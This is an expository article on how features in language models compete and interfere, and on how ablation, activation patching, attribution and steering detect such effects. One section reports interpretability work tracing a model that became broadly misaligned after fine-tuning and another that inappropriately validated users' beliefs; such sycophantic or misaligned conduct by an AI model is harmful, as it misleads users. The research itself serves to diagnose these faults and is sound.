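# Competition and interference between features in language models, and the attribution evidence for it

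## What features are and the ways they can oppose each other

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its internal state at each point in the text is a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these networks, have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, one direction might correspond to "is written in French" and another to "mentions a dog". They call these directions features, and a feature is active to the degree that the vector contains its direction.

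*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports on the order of a hundred active features at each position in a prompt. Some favour different next words, and some weaken other features before the model produces a word. The term "competition" covers both. Researchers have used competition to explain why a model gives a wrong answer when its internal state also seems to contain the right one, or why it gives an answer that mixes two. How well competition explains these errors depends on what the features do to each other, and understanding the possibilities requires a rough picture of how the network is built.

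### From text to a next word

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, and much interpretability work describes transformers in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, starting with attention. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and a layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small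 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention layers are the only place where information moves from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For every position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is an attention score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and maps it back into the stream. The queries and keys determine where a head attends, and the values and final map separately determine what it writes. A head can therefore attend to the right name and still write something that lowers that name's probability.

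MLP layers process each position separately. A linear layer first maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on each neuron, and a second linear layer maps the result back to the stream's dimension.

After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum of contributions from components such as heads and MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call each contribution the component's direct effect. However, before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, a normalisation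 layer divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. This matters a good deal for questions about competition, though interpretability researchers often treat it as a technicality.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model do not stand for a single concept. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, and each neuron helps represent several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to store features this way when each feature is rarely active.

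A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for recovering the directions. It is a small separate network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction of length one, each f is that feature's activation on the current token, and b is a constant. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes every f with a dot product, an offset and a ReLU, so that most of them come out as exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training pushes down two quantities together: the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and the sum of the activations. The second penalty forces the autoencoder to make do with a few active features per token.

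Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they looked most closely at one with 4,096. The training doesn't specify which concepts to find. People name the features afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate them most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) developed the method independently and reported that it takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model.

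In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue for treating an SAE feature's encoder and decoder separately. The encoder's weights give the direction the feature reads, which determines when it switches on, while the decoder's weights give the direction it writes, which determines what changes downstream once it is on. Writing in that direction may raise the logits of particular words. It may also change a query or key in the next attention layer, and so change where heads attend, even if the direction doesn't match any word.

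Some features strongly affect the logits of particular words. Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in Google's Gemma-2-9B promoted a coherent cluster of words, though that share depends on their cut-offs. When they zeroed such features in Gemma-2-9B and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of each feature's top word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For equally large features without such a cluster, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13.

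It is less certain whether the entries in an SAE's dictionary are the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the known problems with SAEs. An SAE can split one feature of the network into several entries. Autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points also score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score does not prove that the features are real. These problems also cast doubt on any claim that two features compete. If the two entries are fragments of one feature, the competition between them may be an artifact of the autoencoder.

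### Four meanings of "competition"

The literature uses "competition" for several separate mechanisms. In shared normalisation, attention weights must add up to one, so a gain for one token is a loss for the rest. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) treats this as a drawback, while *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) treats it as an advantage and designs a computationally efficient form of attention that restores it. Neither paper is about one concept inhibiting another. Interpretability researchers also speak of competition when a head lowers a word's logit (suppression), when two features favour different answers (opposing votes), and when overlapping directions blur each other (interference).

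Interference is a side effect of storing features in overlapping directions. If the directions for "medical text" and "legal text" have a dot product of 0.1, a passage that activates "medical text" at 5 will add 0.5 to the reading for "legal text", even if it contains nothing about law. Shi and colleagues write a linear reading of a feature as its own activation plus a cross-talk term, which is the sum of every other feature's activation times its overlap with the reading direction. A negative overlap lowers the reading. A nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out small amounts of cross-talk, and an inactive feature causes none, so *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures interference from how features are used together as well as from the angles between them.

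In suppression, the model has learned to reduce a particular signal. For instance, an early head copies "Paris" from the prompt toward the output, and a later head writes against "Paris". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such behaviour in some MLP neurons whose output weights pointed nearly opposite to their input weights, as one would expect if the neurons deleted what they read. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists several kinds of component that later researchers have identified, including copy-suppressing heads and suppression neurons, which write against the output, and entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence.

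A feature can suppress a word, an attention score or another feature. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights and normalisation fixed. In that set-up, a feature's input is the sum of signed contributions from earlier features, and the feature switches on only if that sum exceeds a threshold. If the contributions are +3, +1 and −5, the total is −1 and the feature stays off. Without the −5, the total would be 4.

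Interference and suppression can look identical. In both, feature B writes to the residual stream, the readout for feature A gives that output a negative weight, and A's activation falls. The connection is suppression if training put it there because it helps, and interference if not. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) propose measuring this by deleting that one connection and checking whether the network's predictions get worse. If they do, the connection was real. If they stay the same or improve, it was interference. The paper is an informal note, and they ask readers to treat it with low confidence.

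Olah and colleagues also trained the same toy network twice from different random starts, and found that the real connections agreed between the two runs while the accidental ones did not. Size does not reliably distinguish real connections from accidental ones. In the language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the feature for base64 (a way of encoding binary data as letters and digits) had real and accidental connections of overlapping sizes. The deletion test takes too much computation to run on every pair of features in a large model, so most reported connections have not been tested this way.

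Opposing votes occur when features favor different outputs without affecting each other. Suppose that, for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", one active feature adds 4 to the logit of "Canberra", another adds 3 to the logit of "Sydney", and these are the only two candidates. The softmax gives Canberra 73% and Sydney 27%. Each feature contributes what it would have without the other, and their effects conflict only when the contributions are combined.

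### Shared normalisation

The remaining kind of opposition comes from normalisation, and it is the easiest to overlook because no feature or learned connection is responsible for it. For example, if two features at right angles are active at 3 and 4, together they make a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The normalisation layer divides by that length, so the next layer receives the features as 0.6 and 0.8. If the second feature is removed, the vector's length drops to 3, and the first feature's normalised value rises by two thirds, to 1.0. It rises even though nothing was suppressing it and, because the two directions don't overlap, there was no interference between them.

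Real normalisation layers differ from this in their details. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which is still proportional to the length of the mean-subtracted vector. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a "zero-sum dynamic": when one component grows, every component's contribution shrinks in proportion.

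Rushing and Nanda measured the effect in Pythia-160M, a small open research model. They removed one late attention head by replacing its output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on unrelated text. Among the 2% of tokens where the head had contributed most to the correct word, the divisor shrank on 100% with zeros, 98.75% with the average, and 90.66% with the output on unrelated text. A smaller divisor scales up everything left in the stream. They estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of the apparent compensation after a head is removed, across the models they studied.

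Softmax couples the attention weights inside every attention head in the same way. If position j holds weight s_j, a small increase in its score raises its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers each other weight s_k at the rate s_j·s_k. Deleting the position altogether increases the other weights by a common factor. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, deleting the largest changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Edin and colleagues point out that this can mislead a researcher who deletes scores one at a time. If two positions hold weight 0.5 each and carry the same value, deleting either score doesn't change the output, because softmax shifts its weight to the other position. The researcher will conclude that neither position matters, even though deleting both scores changes the output.

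### What happens when one feature goes

The four kinds of opposition produce different results under ablation, in which a researcher removes a feature and sees what changes. Suppose features A and B are both active and the researcher sets B to zero.

| Kind of competition | What happens to A | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, where B suppresses A | A's activation rises, sometimes from zero | Deleting the connection from B to A makes the model's predictions worse |
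| Opposing votes | A's activation stays put, and so does the logit of A's word | The logit of B's word falls |
| Interference | A's reading shifts, up or down, by B's former activation times the overlap | Halving B gives half the shift |
| Shared normalisation | A rescales by the same factor as every other feature that is left | The shift disappears if the divisor is held fixed |

Liu and Deng remove the feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream once, at one layer. A's activation at that layer has already been computed, so the removal doesn't change it. Interference shows up only if one reads A again from the altered stream, and suppression shows up only in the later layers that do the suppressing.

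A word's probability can rise as if it had been released from suppression even when its logit has not changed. In the capital of Australia example, removing the feature that supports "Canberra" raises the probability of "Sydney" from 27% to 95%, but the logit for "Sydney" stays at 3. The probability rises only because the final softmax makes the probabilities of all words sum to one, so lowering one raises the others. Logits are safer to compare, though they are computed after a normalisation layer, where removing one feature can still change the effect of others.

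Most real ablations cause several of these effects at once, since removing a true suppressor also changes the length of the vector. The remedy is to hold the divisors fixed. For *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), researchers recorded the normalisation statistics of GPT-2 small on an untouched run and replayed them while removing heads. They wanted to find backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally supply a name are missing. With the divisors fixed, their score for telling backup heads from the rest rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. So the backup response was genuine, and rescaling had only made it harder to detect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from the GPT-2 models altogether. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, this raised cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by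 only 0.03. Removing LayerNorm also makes a component's direct effect on a logit exact instead of approximate.

Without such a control the sign of an effect can come out wrong. Rushing and Nanda split the change in the correct word's logit after an ablation into two parts:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after. Say the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.2 of it, and the divisor shrinks by enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The head's loss costs the word about 0.2, but the rescaling of everything else gives back 0.3, so the logit ends up about 0.1 higher than it started. Rushing and Nanda observed rises of this sort when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or MLP layer could have compensated. Anyone who saw only the rise would have concluded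 that the head was suppressing the correct word, when in fact it had been helping.

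## How ablation, patching and attribution detect opposition

To find out whether two features oppose each other, researchers remove one of them, replace it with its value from another prompt, or use gradients to estimate what removing it would do. A network with only two features, A and B, is enough to show what each test measures:

A = 1; B = ReLU(1 − wA); logit of word a = A; logit of word b = 2B

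Feature A raises the logit of word a, feature B raises the logit of word b, and the weight w sets how strongly A suppresses B. With w = 0.4, B's activation is 0.6, so the logits are 1 for word a and 1.2 for word b, and the model gives word b a slightly higher probability.

The tests below cannot show whether w is suppression or interference, because the arithmetic is the same for both. Distinguishing them still requires the deletion test that Olah and colleagues proposed.

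### Removing a feature

Ablation replaces a feature's activation x with some other value x₀. Its effect is

effect = M(x₀) − M(x)

where M is a measure of the output, here the gap between the two logits (b minus a). In zero ablation x₀ is 0. In mean ablation it is the feature's average over many prompts, and in resample ablation it is the feature's value on another prompt, picked at random.

Setting A to zero raises the gap from 0.2 to 2.0. Word a loses the 1.0 that A was adding to its logit, and B rises from 0.6 to 1, which adds 0.8 to the logit of word b. The total change of 1.8 doesn't separate these two effects, so the researcher ablates A again while holding B at 0.6. The gap then rises by only 1.0, which is A's direct effect on the logit of word a. The remaining 0.8 comes from A suppressing B. Recording B's activation also helps, because ablating A changes it if A suppresses B, but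 not if A only adds to the logit of the competing word.

The three kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose A is 1 on a quarter of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.25. Mean ablation then changes the gap by 1.35. Resample ablation changes it by 1.8 three times out of four and leaves it unchanged otherwise, for an average of 1.35. Mean and resample ablation agree here because B stays on throughout, so the gap is linear in A. With w = 1.5, A switches B off, and the effects are 3.0 for zero ablation, 2.0 for mean ablation and an average of 2.25 for resample ablation. Mean ablation sets A to 0.25, a value that A never takes in normal operation.

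*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists all three kinds without saying which is best. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation is off-distribution by construction, meaning it puts the network in a state that normal text doesn't produce. This is a bigger concern for attention heads and whole layers, which rarely output zero, than for sparse features, which are zero most of the time.

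Ablating a feature that is already off changes nothing. With w = 1.5, A keeps B off, so only removing A shows that B would otherwise contribute. Ablation can also miss a suppressor when another feature suppresses the same target. If a feature C also suppressed B with a weight of 1.5, removing A alone would leave B's input at −0.5, and B would stay off. In real models, later components may also compensate for the removal, which hides part of the effect.

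The choice of M also matters because a word's probability can rise when nothing was suppressing it, as with Canberra and Sydney. If w = 0 and the logit of word b is fixed at 1.2, ablating A raises the probability of word b from 0.55 to 0.77 because the other word's logit falls. The gap between the logits is misleading in the same way, since it rises by 1.0 while the logit of word b stays at 1.2.

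Measuring probability can also hide real suppression. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name. In one experiment, the correct name had a probability of only about 0.03 before the researchers restored a head, so the head could not lower it by more than 0.03, however strongly it pushed. Logits have no such lower limit. Another common measure, and the example given in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the intervention. It is never negative, so it shows that a component matters but not which way it pushes.

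### Patching from another prompt

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt:

effect = M(prompt 1, with x from prompt 2) − M(prompt 1)

The two prompts usually differ in a single respect. The model shows the behaviour of interest on the "clean" prompt but not on the "corrupted" one. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

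Noising and denoising can identify different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that processes the words "Nobel" and "Peace" through an attention head and a neuron. Noising identifies the two words, the head and the neuron, because breaking any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring just one of the earlier components doesn't restore the behaviour.

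Patching can test the effect of a feature that is off, which ablating that feature cannot. Let w = 1.5 again, and let prompt 1 be the one where A = 1. B is off and the logits are 1 and 0, so the model answers a. On prompt 2, A = 0, B = 1 and the logits are 0 and 2. Patching B from prompt 2 into prompt 1 gives logits of 1 and 2 and changes the answer to b. This shows that B would have decided the answer had it been on, but not what suppressed it. To find that out, the researcher can patch A = 1 into prompt 2 and measure B. B falls from 1 to 0, so A alone is sufficient to suppress it. This test works even when a second suppressor would keep B off on prompt 1 without A.

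*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that a component is the mechanism behind a behaviour just because patching it changes that behaviour. Other pathways may be just as sufficient. For suppression, a successful patch shows that feature A can switch feature B off, but a further test is needed to show that A did so on a given prompt.

Path patching is the most direct way to separate a feature's own effect on the logits from its suppression of other features. It changes a component's value along one connection only. With w = 0.4, setting A to zero only in the input to B raises B to 1 and leaves A's own effect on the logits in place, so the gap moves by 0.8. Setting A to zero only in the input to the logit of word a moves the gap by 1.0. In a transformer, A's output reaches the logits through every later layer and every normalisation divisor,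 so the researcher has to choose which of many paths to test. Ruling out shared normalisation also requires freezing the divisors.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Each ablation or patch takes a separate run of the model, and a dictionary can hold millions of features. Researchers therefore estimate most effects instead of measuring them.

Direct logit attribution is the simplest estimate. It multiplies a component's output by the unembedding direction u of a word and divides by the final normalisation divisor S:

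contribution to the word's logit = (component's output · u) / S

In the two-feature network, direct logit attribution gives A a score of 1 for word a and B a score of 1.2 for word b. It can detect a component that directly lowers a word's logit, because that component gets a negative score. However, it cannot detect one feature suppressing another. The network with w = 0.4 gets exactly the same scores as the one with w = 0 and the logit of b set at 1.2.

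Gradient attribution, often called attribution patching, estimates the whole effect of a replacement, including what happens in later layers:

estimate = (x₀ − x) × ∂M/∂x

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. With w = 0.4, raising A lowers the gap at a rate of 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Ablation lowers A by 1, so the estimated rise in the gap is 1.8, which is exactly right. Like plain ablation, this estimate combines the vote and the suppression. Treating B as a constant during the backward pass isolates the vote.

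When w = 1.5, the estimate fails. B's input is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and would still output zero if A were slightly smaller. The gradient from A to B is therefore zero. Attribution gives 1.0, which is only A's direct contribution to the gap, while ablation moves the gap by 3.0.

| Test applied to A (change in the gap) | w = 0.4 | w = 0, logit of b set at 1.2 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
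| Zero ablation | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Zero ablation with B frozen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Path patching from A to B only | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient attribution | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

B's own score is also zero, whatever the gradient, because its activation is already 0 and replacing it with 0 changes nothing. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have the same gap. Their nodes are active features, and an edge's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight, so a feature that others have fully suppressed has no node and no outgoing edges. Attribution therefore misses suppression when it is complete, and a list of top-scoring features is biased toward those that stayed active.

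Researchers can get around this problem in two ways, each with a drawback. They can attribute B's input rather than its output, which reveals A's contribution of −1.5, but they have to suspect B in advance. They can also take the gradient in a run where B is on. For a patch from A = 0 to A = 1, the predicted change is then −4, while the true change is −3. The estimate is too large in magnitude because ReLU stops B at zero, while the linear approximation lets it go negative.

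Integrated gradients average the gradient over the whole path from x to x₀:

estimate = (x₀ − x) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂x dt, with the gradient taken at x + t(x₀ − x)

As A falls from 1 to 0, B switches on at ⅔. The gap rises at a rate of 1 before that point and 4 after it, so the estimate is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 4 = 3, which is correct. In practice, researchers take the gradient at a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points give 3.1 here and take ten times as much computation as a single gradient.

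### How accurate the estimates are

Zero gradients are one of the ways attribution can differ from activation patching, and several groups have measured the size of the difference in real models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two methods on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects.

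The attribution error was 15% to 22% for indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". It was 7% to 44% for a number-comparison task and 42% to 69% for factual recall. Of the three tasks, attribution was least accurate on factual recall, where researchers often describe answers as competing.

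Most of the error comes from curvature. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, then

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature arises mainly in the layers downstream of the patched component, rather than in the component itself (for example, in a neuron's activation function). The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Baroni and colleagues found attribution no more accurate in a GPT-2 small without LayerNorm than in the original, which is evidence against normalisation as the source.

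Zhang and Wang turn the formula into a warning score, |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's warning score was 1.32.

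They also correct estimates by adding the curvature term, in one step or in several along the path. Five steps cut the error on the name task in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%, which is about as well as integrated gradients does. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. GIM, a gradient method by Edin and colleagues that accounts for softmax, did worse than plain attribution on 12 of 13 tasks by this measure. However, it was designed to find connections, not to score single components.

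None of this guarantees a warning when a feature is fully suppressed. In the two-feature network with w = 1.5, the ReLU is flat around B's current input, so its curvature is zero and the warning score is 0, even though attribution is off by a factor of three. The five-step correction does better, giving 2.8, because some of its steps start where B is on. Zhang and Wang assume smooth functions in their error bounds and leave measuring the effect of an SAE's own nonlinearity to future work.

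For claims about suppression, an error in sign is worse than an error in size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution with activation patching in two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but activation patching gave a negative effect.

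Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors follow a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt, and each component tended to be wrong in the same way across prompts. They therefore patch a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the median error in the sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this cut the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. An error shared across components can push many small positive effects below zero, so weak "suppressors" identified by attribution alone are poor evidence of suppression.

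### Ranking features and checking them by steering

When a dictionary is too large to test feature by feature, researchers often use attribution to make a shortlist and then test the shortlist by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the stream:

h ← h + αd

A negative α weakens the feature. If the researcher raises A from 1 to 2 in the network with w = 0.4, the logit of word a rises by 1 and the logit of word b falls by 0.8. Like ablation, steering therefore mixes votes and suppression unless the researcher also records B.

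Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used this two-step method at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their first model had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. They then looked for the latents (entries in the SAE's dictionary) that had made the misaligned answer more likely.

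For each latent they estimated how much the loss on a completion (the negative log of its probability) would rise under mean ablation. If a is the model's activation vector, ā its average over many prompts and g the gradient of the loss with respect to a, the estimate is

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A latent scores high if its direction makes the completion more likely and it is more active than usual. They averaged each latent's score over the prompt tokens, subtracted the score for the aligned answer from the score for the misaligned one, and averaged the differences over pairs. They kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference. Their dictionaries typically have 2 million latents, so ablating each one would have taken too much compute.

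To test the ranking, they steered the misaligned model away from each latent, steered a separate, aligned model toward it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They compared the results with those for random latents and for the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than in either comparison group, and the average change was larger. The same held in a second case, with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent, which responds to heated political argument, ranked first in both cases. Steering toward it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

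The steering results are good evidence that the ranking finds latents that influence behaviour, but they don't show how the latents influence one another. A latent that favours the misaligned answer may outweigh the others' effect on the output or reduce their activation, and the score is the same either way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that the estimate is poor when the gradient comes from the plateau of a sigmoid, and suggest using integrated gradients. They use the raw projection on d rather than the SAE's thresholded activation, so a latent that is off can still get a score. However, a later feature that is fully suppressed passes no gradient back.

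Skipping the steering and relying on what a feature seems to mean is also risky. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes, describes two features that are active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Both raise the logits of words for green, and similar texts activate them. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature connects to features for colour codes, and when the question is about the hex code of green, inhibiting it changes the answer to the code for blue. So two features that appear to promote the same word may not both affect the answer, and a null result from ablation may hold only for the prompt tested.

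### Pushing the network out of its normal range

Steering too strongly can make a weak connection look decisive. Suppose w is only 0.1, so that A lowers B from 1 to 0.9 in normal operation. If the researcher multiplies A by 15, B's input drops to −0.5 and B switches off. The result looks like the network with w = 1.5, though on real text A never switches B off. Some published experiments scale features by up to 15 times, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025).

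Steering a feature below zero causes a similar error. With w = 0.4, pushing A down to −1 raises B to 1.4, although B never exceeds 1 when A stays in its normal range. Normalisation can also lower one feature's value when another is amplified, even if the two are unconnected. In the earlier example of two such features active at 3 and 4, multiplying the first by 15 lowers the second's normalised value from 0.8 to 0.09. A sensible check is to repeat the experiment at several strengths, including ones the feature reaches on ordinary text, and to hold the normalisation divisors fixed.

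Ordinary patching can also move activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues give a simple proof for activations that fill a disc of radius r. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. They also found such departures in practice with three common methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. In others, which they call pernicious, the intervention activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text, and this pathway produces the expected answer.

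Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the two apart. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network far enough. Because they could turn the pathways off, Liu and Chen knew which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

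On a task about pronoun gender, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying misleading successes, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is guessing. A better method clamps later neurons to the range they show in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range. On the three larger models, its score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

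It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred the method from using the direction that carried the real signal. The low rates suggest that ordinary patches rarely have this problem, but the test is poor at detecting unusual combinations of normal values.

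### The dispute over patching a single direction

The best-known argument about misleading interventions concerns patches that change one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length one, h the activation on the prompt being run and h′ the activation on the other prompt, the patched activation is

h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a three-unit network that copies its input. For input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

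Suppose we now run the network on x = 1 and patch from x′ = 5 along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neither unit carries the input to the output, even though the patch appears to show where the network stores its input. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch moved part of this difference into the dormant second unit.

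They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task. The patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, and they scored it by the percentage drop in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Patching the entire activation of the layer 8 MLP gave −8%, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. Patching a single direction within that activation gave 46.7%. They had found this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%.

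Makelov and colleagues point out that the result can equivalently be described as the layer holding two signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. On that description, the patch has uncovered a hidden conflict. They consider this implausible because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and think these cases show how networks spread information over many units. They apply the same check to the third unit, which is the "good" direction in the three-unit network. After removing the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero, the patch yields 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a direction that everyone accepts.

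The figure depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives the full 5, but so does patching along the misleading direction at that length. At the shortened length, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the good one. The check therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network under either scaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the three units swaps the directions' roles, so the toy network cannot settle the argument.

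Wu and colleagues object that the learned direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, which they count as a failure to find anything. The defence is that several components in a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a shift of almost half the logit difference from one component is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, have since explained why patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have the larger effect only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 case, the effect was 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole layer, which implies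 about −55% for the rest of the layer.

This opposition can result from how the direction was trained. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so DAS selects a direction whose effect the rest of the activation partly cancels. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, just before the output, a direction trained this way on a movie-review task had three times the effect of swapping the entire prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

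Their result also complicates the example that Makelov and colleagues present as a success. They trained a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 on the same task, and further experiments supported its role in the model. Patching that direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. A direction computed from the attention heads' gradients, without rewarding the effect of the patch, scored only 111.5%. So a direction can play a real role in the model even when its measured strength is inflated. Before claiming that one subspace works against the rest of its layer, researchers should patch the whole layer, then retrain the direction with an objective that doesn't reward exceeding the whole layer's effect.

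## Theory and toy models of interference

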